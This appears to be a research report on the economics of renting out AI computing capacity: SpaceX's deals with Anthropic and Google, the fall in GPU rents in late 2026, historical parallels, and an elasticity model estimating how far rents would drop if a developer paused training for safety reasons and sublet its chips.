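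A customer that SpaceX calls "Customer B" supplied 34.5 per cent of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.03 billion ($1.68 billion a month). Bloomberg reported at the end of October that Customer B was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors considers the identification sound but not certain, and notes that the monthly figure lies between the original fee and the new one, as expected if SpaceX was still delivering chips. The quarterly total is also close to the $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing that Anthropic blamed for its lower margin that quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied most of that computing.

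In late November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that these rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic accounted for only about a third in the third-quarter accounts, but the claim is plausible at the newer rates. At $3.9 billion a month, rentals would bring in $11.7 billion a quarter, or 55 per cent of total revenue if SpaceX's other revenue stayed at about $9.5 billion.

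Alderson estimates that, at the original rates, income from the two contracts would cover the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centres in about 18 months. His estimate leaves out operating costs and the chips' loss of value. Leaving out electricity makes little difference, because he puts the cost for 300 megawatts at about $160 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what Anthropic was paying annually. The loss of value matters more, because the chips may rent for much less by the end of the 18 months.

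SpaceX's AI business as a whole still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter, even after the first rental income, because it also had to pay for developing Grok and expanding its data centres. A developer that paused would have similar costs for staff, safety research and existing products, and its rental income could help with those only after covering the rent it owed on the chips.

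SpaceX has also bartered computing capacity. In April 2026, it agreed to provide GPUs to Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, and to develop models with it. A related agreement gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which SpaceX later exercised. The prospectus gives no rental price for those GPUs. A developer in a long pause could similarly trade chip time for data, software or a stake in another company, though it could not pay that month's cloud bill with them.

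### How SpaceX's position differed from a paused developer's

SpaceX owned its chips, so it needed no one's consent to rent them out, and the rental income was nearly all extra money because it had already paid for the hardware. It also ran the data centres, so it could promise repairs and uptime directly. A pausing developer that rents its chips would need its provider's consent to sublet them and would have to rely on the provider's technicians. It could offer a three-year term only if its own contract had at least three years left.

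SpaceX signed at a very good time, in May during the shortage, when one buyer was willing to take an entire data centre. Anthropic has since returned H200s to SpaceX, and SpaceX has cut its prices. A pausing developer may face a much weaker market than SpaceX did in May, because it can't choose when it will find a danger in one of its models.

SpaceX could also wait for a good offer because, although its idle chips were losing value, it faced no monthly bill from a cloud provider. It had some reason to hurry, since its stock-market listing was planned for June. Axios reports that the Anthropic deal let it avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down on unused chips before then. If Anthropic knew that, SpaceX was in a weaker bargaining position than the price it got suggests. A paused developer would be in a weaker position still, because its pause would probably be public and every potential tenant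 would know that it was paying for chips it could not use.

During a shortage, a large tenant may accept an uncertain term without demanding a discount, which would help a developer that expects to resume training and wants its chips back at short notice. Tenants normally want certainty, but SpaceX kept the right to take back its capacity on 90 days' notice and still charged more than the rent on one-year contracts. It told investors that it might need the capacity for its own projects. When Anthropic expanded the deal, however, the new terms ruled out any notice before January or March 2027. A developer that agreed to such terms could not resume training on those chips in the meantime.

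SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator in June that the capacity rented to Anthropic "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. SpaceX had an incentive to make replacing Anthropic sound easy, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts, partly on the grounds that its business did not depend on them. The Google contract four days later gives the claim some support, but if those chips were new, it doesn't show that SpaceX could have found another tenant for Colossus 1.

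Much of Colossus 1 was already surplus, so SpaceX did not have to stop any work to free the chips. A paused developer would first have to halt its training, save the results and remove its models and data. SpaceX also had a willing tenant and no landlord, yet it did not charge the full fee until two months after signing. On that schedule, a developer that paused for six weeks would have resumed work before it earned the full fee.

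### Meta's plan to sell spare capacity

On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was also building a cloud service to sell its excess AI capacity (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Meta put Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, and two other senior figures in charge of a new unit called Meta Compute. The company was deciding whether to rent out raw computing capacity, as CoreWeave does, or to run AI models on its own chips and charge customers to use them, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service.

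Bloomberg's unnamed sources described the plans as early and liable to change. Their account is evidence that Meta expected to have a surplus and thought it could sell it, but the report gave no customers, prices or volumes from which to estimate earnings. Investors welcomed the news because they were worried about how much Meta was spending on AI. A developer that pauses might similarly reassure its shareholders or lenders with a credible plan to rent out idle chips, even before the plan produces any income.

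Meta is more like SpaceX than like a paused developer that rents its computing capacity. Meta can sell time in its own data centres as it likes, although it would need CoreWeave's written approval to rent out capacity it has contracted from CoreWeave. It was also planning the business months in advance. A developer that started from nothing on the day it paused would lack the sales staff, billing systems and customer support that a cloud service needs, so renting to a single large customer would be much easier than running a service like the one Meta planned.

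A pausing developer would also face the choice between Meta's two products, running models for customers and renting out chips. Running models can earn more per chip and may not need the provider's consent. But a developer that found its newest model dangerous might have to offer older or open-weight models at lower prices. It would also need enough users to keep the chips in use, whereas a wholesale tenant pays for the whole cluster from the first day.

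### Resale by startups

Startups that sublet part of a rented cluster are more like a paused developer, because they still owe rent on chips they no longer need, but there is much less information about them. SemiAnalysis heard early in 2026 that customers were subletting parts of their clusters, but it did not publish what they charged or how many GPUs were involved. Rents were rising at the time, so some of these customers may have sublet for profit rather than because they had too many chips.

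By December, the motive had changed for at least some developers. On 3 December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* raised the question of whether AI developers had committed to more servers than they could use. Brokers described startups quietly trying to offload capacity. About a week earlier, the same publication had reported unsold servers and falling rents, so these startups were selling in a weakening market, as a paused developer might have to.

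The evidence comes from unnamed brokers, who are well placed to notice such a change early because a startup with unwanted servers is likely to call them first. However, brokers also hear about offers that never lead to a rental, and two brokers may count the same cluster if its tenant approaches both. They earn commissions, so they benefit when tenants believe that others are selling and list their own chips. Their account doesn't include prices or volumes, so it can't show how much of their rent the startups were recovering.

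A startup that advertises unused servers tells investors that it misjudged its needs and tells potential tenants that it is under pressure to rent them out. A broker can hide the startup's name until a serious tenant appears. OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly stay anonymous if they offered tens of thousands of GPUs after announcing a pause, because few other companies could be offering that many.

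Larger handovers between developers have happened too. Axios mentions that in 2024 OpenAI took over capacity originally intended for Musk, but gives no price. A developer that paused shortly before a large delivery might find a replacement customer more easily than one with chips already in use, because there would be no cluster to clear out first.

The best public figures for what tenants earn from resale are still Cheah's, from H100 auctions in August 2024, at $1 to $2 an hour. A startup that had signed at the early-2023 midpoint of $3.05 an hour would have recovered 33 to 66 per cent of its rent for the hours it sold, before any fees.

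## What happened to prices when much capacity came free at once?

In November 2026, Anthropic reportedly decided to give up about 50,000 H200s that it rented from SpaceX. Rents for several Nvidia chips fell sharply in the same few weeks, but almost all of the measured falls came before the news about the H200s, and SpaceX was not offering the chips to new tenants until early 2027. The episode is therefore less useful as a guide to a safety pause than it first appears. Two older episodes involved far more hardware, though the evidence on prices is weaker. In 2022 the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using graphics cards, and in 2024 and 2025 many of China's new AI data centres stood idle.

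### October to December 2026

The B300 was the first chip to get cheaper to rent. Ornn's index of completed B300 rentals peaked at about $14.30 an hour in mid-October, while its B200 index kept rising until 8 November and its H200 index until 11 November. In early November, Nvidia's order book and most rental prices still pointed to a shortage. SemiAnalysis had found rents rising when it last updated its market model, only a few weeks before it changed its view.

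Earlier in November, Anthropic executives told stock analysts that the company's rental agreement with SpaceX would not continue past mid-2027, according to *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies followed around 19 November. On 23 November, Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he resigned.

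On Tuesday 24 November, SemiAnalysis sent its institutional clients a report describing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown" (quoted by Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI*). Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6 per cent that day, and CoreWeave's and Nebius's fell 11 per cent. The fullest public account of the report appeared within two days in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). According to that account, SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips, and Anthropic would not renew its lease on the H200s. Musk confirmed the price cut. Later press stories mostly repeat its figures, so they do not confirm one another.

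Musk disputed that Anthropic was leaving. He first claimed SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic might want to return old H200s and rent more Blackwells.

By the end of the month, The Information was reporting much larger falls on long contracts. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, relayed The Information's finding that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, said on 30 November that if the reports were right, the fall had only begun.

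The table gives the main price changes in dollars per GPU-hour. The Ornn peaks for all three chips are calculated from the later prices and the reported percentage falls.

| Kind of price | Before | Late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, Ornn index | About $14.30, mid-October | $10.87 | −24% |
| H200, Ornn index | About $7.77, 11 November | $6.53 | −16% |
| B200, Ornn index | About $9.95, 8 November | $9.07 | −9% |
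| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX's posted rate | $15–15.50 | $10–12 | −20% to −35% |
| B200 and B300 leases of three to five years, Featherless AI | October average | – | −20% |
| Some multi-year contracts for the newest chips | A few weeks earlier | – | −30% to −40% |

The figure for Featherless AI comes from Eugene Cheah, whose company had just signed the leases. It is the most concrete evidence on long contracts because it describes one named buyer's deals. But Cheah compares his own price with a market average, which a good negotiator could have beaten in October too.

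### A fall from a very high level

Even after the November declines, rents were far above their level at the end of the summer. Ornn's B200 price of $9.07 was 34 per cent higher than on 7 September, and its H200 price of $6.53 was 43 per cent higher. Parekh puts the B200's rise since late August at 48 per cent. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported on 22 November that rents for the older H100 had risen by almost 60 per cent in a year, while Nvidia's share price had fallen by nearly half since October.

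These indexes also move a lot without any known release of chips. In May 2026, during the shortage, Ornn's H200 index fell from $7 to about $4 in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. Commentators also took that as a warning about demand. By November the index was above $7 again. A fall of 16 per cent in 12 days is therefore well within the H200's recent range, and its coinciding with a news story is not enough reason to look for a special cause.

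SemiAnalysis' hourly composite filters out implausible jumps, so it could take longer to show a sudden drop. But the firm's data showed B200 rents slipping in November, in line with Ornn's.

### What SpaceX's new prices mean

SpaceX's price cut for small clusters started from an unusually high price. Until November, a small customer paid about $15 an hour for a Blackwell chip, while Google's contract works out to roughly $11.46. SpaceX资讯 interprets the difference as a scarcity premium, which small customers paid because they had few alternatives. They now pay $10 to $12, about the same as the largest tenants.

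SpaceX may also have cut its prices in response to a falling market. In mid-October, B300s were renting for about $14.30 on Ornn's index, not far below SpaceX's rate. By 23 November the index had fallen to $10.87, close to the middle of SpaceX's new range. We don't know which Blackwell chips SpaceX's prices cover, so the match could be partly coincidence, but the timing is consistent with SpaceX lowering its posted price after the prices of completed rentals had fallen. According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX also had reason to cut early because most of its leases are short and it expects to install large numbers of Nvidia's next chips in 2027.

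SpaceX offered the cluster of returned H200s at about $5 per chip per hour for early 2027, 23 per cent below Ornn's $6.53. On 50,000 chips, that difference comes to about $56 million a month. Some of it would exist in any market, since a tenant for 50,000 chips expects a bulk discount and would be committing to rent them months ahead. The rest is probably because SpaceX expects H200 rents to keep falling. The $5 is an asking price, so the eventual tenant may pay less.

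Yet $5 may be more than Anthropic was paying. Its first fee averaged $5.27 across a fleet that included newer and more valuable chips, so it probably paid less than that for the H200s. If it paid less than $5, SpaceX was hoping to rent out returned chips, two generations old, for more than its first tenant had paid in the spring. Similarly, a developer that had locked in a rent before the summer could have rented out its chips at 23 per cent below the current market price and still covered its bill.

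### Large clusters and small ones

On 28 November, Musk posted that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He repeated this in early December, adding that the cheaper clusters were those that did not need high-speed networking. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) also quotes Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, as saying that companies looking for 1,024 GPUs or more could not find enough even when they offered more than November's prices.

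Both men profit from high rental prices, Musk as a supplier and Baker as an investor. SpaceX's average price can also rise without any customer paying more for the same chip. Anthropic was due to receive the last of its ordered capacity in December, and if those chips were mostly new and expensive, they would raise the average.

The claim is still plausible because large training runs need a single connected cluster, so small clusters could be plentiful while large ones remained scarce. SpaceX's price list offers some support, since its cuts applied to small Blackwell clusters. The H200 offer is harder to reconcile with the claim, because SpaceX was offering a large cluster of 50,000 chips for less than the going rate. The chips' age may explain the low price, or the site may be awkward to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes delays and mismatched chips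 when SpaceX tried to connect its older data centre to the others, although it is not certain that the returned H200s are there.

A developer that paused would own or rent the kind of cluster that Musk and Baker describe as scarce. However, Baker attributes the scarcity to AI developers' research. He expects developers to test more methods before each release, and AI-assisted research to multiply the number of experiments. A research pause would therefore reduce the premium for large clusters, and a joint pause could eliminate it.

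### Why long contracts fell more than short ones

In November, Ornn's index of short-term B200 rental prices fell by about 9 per cent, while prices for some multi-year contracts for advanced chips reportedly fell by 30 to 40 per cent. One would expect this difference if people in the market were reacting more to fear of a surplus in 2027 than to an existing surplus in 2026.

The rent on a three-year contract is roughly the average rent that the two sides expect over those years. If they expect $9 in the first year, $8 in the second and $7 in the third, they would agree on about $8. Suppose they then hear that many new chips are coming, and expect $8, $4.50 and $3 instead. Even if nobody returns any chips, the short-term rent falls by 11 per cent and the three-year rent falls by 35 per cent, to about $5.17.

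The reported falls could overstate the change across the market, because they apply to "some" contracts and a seller desperate for cash will accept a lower price than most. Cheah's discount of 20 per cent, on leases of three to five years, suggests that not every buyer got 30 to 40 per cent off.

In late November, a developer would have given up much less by renting out its chips a month at a time than by signing a three-year sublease. But with monthly rentals, it would have risked rents then falling as far as the long contracts implied.

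### Other reasons for rents to fall

SemiAnalysis expected the US remote-access rule on Chinese companies to send more chips to the United States, because data centres in Southeast Asia would lose Chinese tenants and suppliers would redirect chips meant for the region. 财联社 also names the rule as a cause of a short-term surplus. But the government issued it around 19 November, a month after B300 rents peaked and more than a week after B200 and H200 rents did, so it could have caused the earlier declines only if sellers had anticipated it. It better explains the falls in long-term rents reported at the end of November.

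The bank JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow by 43 per cent, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, compared with 61 per cent growth the year before (cited by Parekh). The forecast was five months old by November, so it can't have surprised anyone by itself. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia indicated in late August that its 2027 production could fall about $100 billion short of what its customers wanted, though Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers to order early. The change in November was probably that fewer people believed demand would keep up with the new supply.

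财联社 also blames higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which reduced AI companies' demand for chips. A neocloud without a finished building can't use the servers it has ordered. If it tries to sell them, hardware prices fall, which lowers the long-term rent a new owner needs to charge. But 星島日報 cites an analysis in which tight credit raises H100 rents, because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones. Credit problems could therefore explain why rents for new chips fell while H100 rents held up.

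Huang's resignation from Nvidia and his return, followed by a Senate hearing about chips reaching China, probably had little direct effect on rents, because these events changed neither the number of chips in data centres nor the amount of work customers had for them. They may have affected rents indirectly through the stock market, since a neocloud whose shares drop by 11 per cent in a day has more trouble raising money and more reason to rent out its chips quickly.

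Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents and the price of AI tokens, the units of text that models process, had moved in opposite directions during 2026. Parekh's figures show the gap growing from late August, as B200 rents rose by 48 per cent and Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent. An AI company that pays more for each chip and earns less for each token can keep going only if it sells many more tokens or gets more of them out of each chip.

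For a while, companies seem to have managed that. But *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) mentions measurements by OpenRouter and Ramp, two companies with data on AI purchases, that showed overall spending stalling. If total spending was flat while the average token price halved, customers were using about twice as many tokens. So chips weren't necessarily idle, but developers had less new revenue to pay rising rents. This may be the main reason the autumn rise ended.

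Faisal also summarises what brokers told The Information about startups with too many servers. One well-known startup was reselling capacity although its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month, and a broker expected more companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. If this second-hand account is right, part of the supply in late 2026 came from healthy companies with temporary gaps in their schedules. These companies would compete directly with a developer subletting during a short pause.

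### What the returned H200s can explain

The returned cluster of 50,000 H200s is a small part of the market. On JPMorgan's estimate for 2026, suppliers ship that many new AI chips in little more than a day, although those chips vary greatly in speed. An H200 has the same on-paper speed as an H100, and by that measure the cluster equals about 3 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and less than half a per cent of the world's. A halt to all research at OpenAI could have freed as much as 26 times that capacity.

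The timing also counts against the H200s as a cause. All the Ornn price falls in the table happened by 24 November, the day SemiAnalysis told its clients about the lease. Brokers and prospective tenants may have known earlier, because SpaceX was already looking for a replacement and Anthropic's executives had told analysts that the larger agreement would end. But B300 rents peaked weeks before any of this became known.

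If the returned chips had pushed prices down, H200 prices should have fallen more than those of other types. They fell by 16 per cent, almost exactly the average of the B200's 9 per cent and the B300's 24 per cent. The periods differ slightly and Ornn's indexes can be based on few deals, so these figures could miss a small effect, but they provide no evidence of a large one.

The news may have mattered more as a sign that Anthropic could give up far more capacity later. At $5 per chip-hour, the returned cluster would rent for about $183 million a month, roughly 6 per cent of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX each month from December. If Anthropic left completely in mid-2027, SpaceX would have to find customers for capacity worth about 17 times as much as the cluster. Anyone signing a three-year contract in November had to consider that possibility, which could have lowered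 long-term rents before Anthropic returned anything.

SpaceX's own offer is the only price that clearly depends on the returned chips. SpaceX, a large landlord, thought it needed to ask up to 23 per cent less than the current market rate to rent out 50,000 older chips a few months ahead. For the reasons already given, the size of the release can't explain all of that discount. A pausing developer could face a larger discount, because it would have more chips to rent out and less time to do so.

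Anthropic's total demand for computing was also still rising, since it gave up old chips while SpaceX was delivering many more new ones, whereas a pausing developer's demand would fall. On the other hand, Anthropic's H200 lease was ending, so SpaceX bore the risk of a lower rent. A developer that sublet its chips during a pause would bear that risk itself.

### The graphics cards that Ethereum no longer needed

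A change to the cryptocurrency Ethereum freed far more hardware at once. Until September 2022, miners secured Ethereum's records by running a repetitive calculation, mostly on graphics cards, in return for newly issued coins. On 15 September the network switched to proof of stake, in which participants put up coins as a deposit instead of doing calculations, so every card that had been mining Ethereum lost that income the same day.

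Just before the switch, Ethereum's network was performing about 900 trillion calculations a second. An Nvidia RTX 3080, a popular gaming card, managed about 100 million, so the network's output equaled that of roughly 9 million of them. The actual number of cards is uncertain because many were slower and some miners used machines built only for mining. Many owners moved their cards to smaller currencies, such as Ethereum Classic, whose computing power rose several-fold. But those currencies issued a fixed amount of new coins regardless of how many people mined them. When four times as many cards share the same reward, each earns a quarter as much, and many miners soon turned their machines off.

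Most of the fall in used-card prices came before the switch, so prices did not collapse after it. A used RTX 3080 sold on eBay for about $1,400 in January 2022, about $700 in late summer, before the switch, and about $600 a couple of months after it.

It is hard to say how much of the earlier fall was due to the approaching switch. Ethereum's developers had announced the switch years in advance, so anyone buying a card for mining in 2022 knew it might have only months of use. But cryptocurrencies were also in a slump. The price of ether, Ethereum's coin, fell from about $3,700 at the start of the year to about $1,600 just before the switch, which would have cut miners' income by more than half in any case. Shops and card makers also had too much stock. Five days after the switch, Nvidia announced its next generation of gaming cards, which gave buyers a reason to pay less for the old ones.

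These were also sale prices, which reflect all the work a card can do in the rest of its life, while a monthly rent reflects only what people will pay now. Ethereum's miners were leaving for good, so sale prices had to adjust to a permanent surplus. A six-month safety pause would probably lower monthly rents much more than the chips' resale value. Gamers also bought many of the freed cards, but large AI clusters have no comparable group of new customers waiting for a lower price.

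Still, the episode suggests that if potential tenants learn of a pause before the developer has signed any subleases, they can hold off on signing, and the price may fall. A developer that finds a danger unexpectedly might have an advantage over Ethereum's miners if it can approach tenants before the news spreads.

### China's idle data centres

China built AI data centres quickly in 2023 and 2024, often with local government support, and many had trouble finding tenants. MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025) cites Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused, though it is unclear how those reports measured use. The article also reports more than 500 announced projects, of which at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024.

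H100 rents in China fell steeply over the same period. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply but experts say no cause for panic* gives a monthly rent of 120,000 to 180,000 yuan early in 2024 and about 75,000 yuan later that year. These must be rents for a server with eight cards, although the article describes them as per card, because 75,000 yuan per card would be more than $14 an hour, several times what H100s cost elsewhere. On that basis, the rent fell from $2.88–4.32 per GPU-hour to about $1.80, a drop of 38 to 58 per cent.

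China's idle capacity explains only part of that fall, since H100s became cheaper elsewhere too. In SemiAnalysis' survey, the midpoint for one-year contracts fell 29 per cent, from $2.80 in the first quarter of 2024 to $2.00 in the fourth. If China's rents would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, local conditions account for a further 9 to 29 percentage points. The comparison is rough because KrASIA does not give contract lengths and the Chinese starting price covers a wide range.

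The H100 was also an unusual chip to rent in China. US export rules had barred Nvidia from selling it there since 2022, so its early price probably included a premium for scarcity and legal risk. Most of the idle centres would have held other chips. These would have affected H100 rents mainly by attracting customers who could use them instead, but switching might have been expensive for customers whose software was written for Nvidia's best hardware.

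Developers had also put many of the centres in remote provinces, where land and electricity were cheap. These sites suited long training runs but not services that had to answer users quickly, so they were of little use to a company in Shanghai once demand shifted towards running finished models. An H100 therefore still rented for $1.80 an hour even though most of the new capacity was unused.

The same mismatch could limit how far a developer's freed chips lower market rents. Amazon's Trainium chips, for instance, would probably do little to lower H100 rents. But like the Chinese data-centre owners, the developer could earn nothing from its chips while market rents stayed fairly high.

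## How far would one developer's sell-off push rents down?

No large AI developer has yet put most of its research chips on the rental market at once, so the effect on rents has to be estimated with a model. The simplest model uses the number of chips the developer releases, the number everyone else already uses, and how strongly customers respond to lower rents. In this model, releasing half of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have lowered rents by about 5 to 11 per cent if every other user could have taken some of it, but by 37 to 60 per cent if only a tenth of them could.

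### The price formula

Over a few months, the number of chips in data centres hardly depends on the rent. Owners have already bought them, and switching them off would save only the electricity, which costs little compared with the rent. If a developer stops using its chips, rents have to fall until other customers want those chips.

The size of the fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *e* is the same at every price, the number of chips that other customers want is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the rent. Before the pause, they use Q chips at a rent of P₀. If the developer releases q chips, the others have to use Q + q at a new rent, P₁. Dividing one quantity by the other gives (Q + q)/Q = (P₁/P₀)^(−e), and therefore:

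P₁/P₀ = (1 + q/Q)^(−1/e)

If *e* is 1, the percentage fall in rents equals the released chips' share of the total, q/(Q + q). If *e* is 0.5, a small release lowers rents by about twice that percentage.

When a developer pauses and rents out its chips, the fall in its own demand and the rise in supply to others involve the same chips, so they should be counted only once. If there are 100 chips in the world and the developer uses 10, everyone else uses 90 before the pause and can use 100 after it. Counting both effects would give them 110, which is more than exist.

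Who offers the chips also makes no difference. If Anthropic let a short-term rental lapse, the provider would look for a new tenant, so those chips belong in q along with any that Anthropic sublet. If Anthropic also cancelled capacity it had planned to add later, q would grow when those chips arrived.

### One million chips

Suppose a developer releases one million chips and everyone else uses 25.4 million. The total of 26.4 million is JPMorgan's estimate of shipments in 2025 (10.1 million) and 2026 (16.3 million), as Parekh reports it. Rents would fall by about 4 per cent if *e* is 1 and 7 per cent if *e* is 0.5. If only a tenth of the other chips are open to new rental deals, Q drops to 2.54 million and rents would fall by about 28 and 49 per cent respectively.

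The share of the market that can respond therefore matters more than the difference between these two elasticities. If contracts last three years on average and end at an even rate, about 8 per cent of rented chips come up for renewal each quarter. The world's stock of AI computing has also been tripling each year, so about 24 per cent of it is less than three months old. Together, renewals and new chips make up about 30 per cent of the stock. But SemiAnalysis found in the spring of 2026 that customers often book new chips long before they arrive. If customers had booked every new chip, only the renewals, about 6 per cent of the stock, would be open to new contracts.

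Both figures could be too high, because they treat the whole stock as rented. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these companies use part of it for their own AI laboratories and for products such as search and advertising.

On the other hand, a customer on a long contract has to keep paying for the chips it has, but it can still rent more. If rents fell by a quarter, a company with three years left on its contract could add a cluster, though it would need time to find the money, prepare its software and decide what to run. A reasonable guess is therefore a tenth of the market in the first weeks of a pause, about a third in the first few months, and the whole market after a year.

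### Estimates by developer and by chip

JPMorgan's figures count every chip equally, although on paper a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100. They also include chips still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents instead, and estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

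The table uses the 16 million figure and the developers' fleet sizes in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It assumes that each developer releases half its capacity, which is roughly the share Epoch AI estimates OpenAI devoted to research in 2025. Other companies may divide their capacity differently. Each pair of figures gives the fall in rents first if *e* is 1, then if *e* is 0.5.

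| Developer pausing | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Fall if all other users can expand | Fall if only a tenth can |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 5% / 11% | 37% / 60% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 5% / 10% | 34% / 57% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 4% / 7% | 28% / 48% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 3% / 6% | 24% / 43% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 2% / 4% | 16% / 30% |
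| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 2.93 million | 9% / 17% | 50% / 75% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 19% / 35% | 70% / 91% |

The fleet sizes are uncertain, especially DeepMind's, which could be 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide and all users could expand their use, OpenAI's release of chips would lower rents by 7 to 14 per cent.

The shares have probably grown since. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to grow about fourfold during the year, and the world's to roughly triple. On those forecasts, OpenAI would end 2026 with about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic with 4.8 million, out of 48 million worldwide. Half of OpenAI's fleet would be 7 per cent of the world's capacity, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. However, research probably takes up less of each fleet than it did, which would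 reduce the shares.

The effect on rents also depends on the type of chip. The mix in Epoch AI's model implies that OpenAI had about 640,000 H100s and H200s and 430,000 Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, so the example of one million chips is close to its whole fleet. By then, Nvidia's sales had moved largely to Blackwell, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A release of Blackwell chips would soon be small relative to the growing number in use, whereas a release of H100s would add to a stock that is hardly growing.

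Trainium2 is a special case because Anthropic may use most of the chips in existence. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic had about 58 per cent of all Trainium2 capacity if the chips made up half of its fleet. Releasing half of that would put 29 per cent of all Trainium2 capacity on the market. If customers treated Trainium2 as a separate market, its rent would fall by 29 per cent if *e* is 1 and by 50 per cent if *e* is 0.5. The fall would be smaller if the lower rent led some customers to switch from Nvidia chips.

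### How strongly do customers respond to price?

There is no good public estimate of the elasticity of demand for GPU-hours. It can't be estimated from past rents, because demand itself kept changing, as it did when H100 rents recovered in early 2026.

The closest evidence comes from the market for tokens. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open-weight model at different prices, so the economists could see how much business a company gained by charging less. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one provider on one day.

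When they adjusted only for the date and features such as speed, they found an elasticity of 0.55. That figure is too low, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Comparing providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. In their preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity, the estimate was 1.11. The standard error was 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5.

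An elasticity of 1.11 is too high for a fall in rents across the whole market. A provider that cuts its price can win customers from others selling the same model, but if every provider cuts its price, the extra use has to come from people who want more tokens. Demirer and colleagues consider the market-wide elasticity substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. However, the estimate does not cover the long run, when demand could respond more strongly because companies may take months to find new uses for cheaper tokens.

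*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, reports a much weaker response. Models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. If that held for chips, renting out half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have cut rents by about 60 per cent, even with every other user able to expand. But the study compares expensive, capable models with cheap, weak ones, so it has the same problem as the 0.55 estimate, only worse. It shows that customers care about more than price when choosing a model, but doesn't measure how much more computing they would buy if all of it became cheaper.

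Lisk (2026), a student paper from New York University, also found that OpenRouter's users do not switch readily between models. Among the ten most-used products, when one product's price rose by 1 per cent, use of another in the same group (open-weight or proprietary) rose by about 0.13 per cent on average. A developer that used its freed chips to sell an older model cheaply might therefore win few customers from its rivals.

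### From tokens to GPU-hours

The elasticity for GPU-hours can differ from the one for tokens because chips are only part of the cost of a token. If chip rent makes up 60 per cent of a token's price and falls by 10 per cent, a seller that passes on the whole saving cuts its token price by 6 per cent. Sellers may also use more chip time per token when chips are cheap, for instance by spending less on engineers who make the software efficient. The standard economic formula for this kind of demand combines the two effects:

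e(GPU-hours) = k × e(tokens) + (1 − k) × σ

Here k is chip rent's share of the price of a token, and σ measures how readily sellers use chips in place of other inputs. The formula assumes that competition forces sellers to pass on their savings. If k is 0.6, the token elasticity is 0.8 and σ is 0.3, the elasticity for GPU-hours is 0.6.

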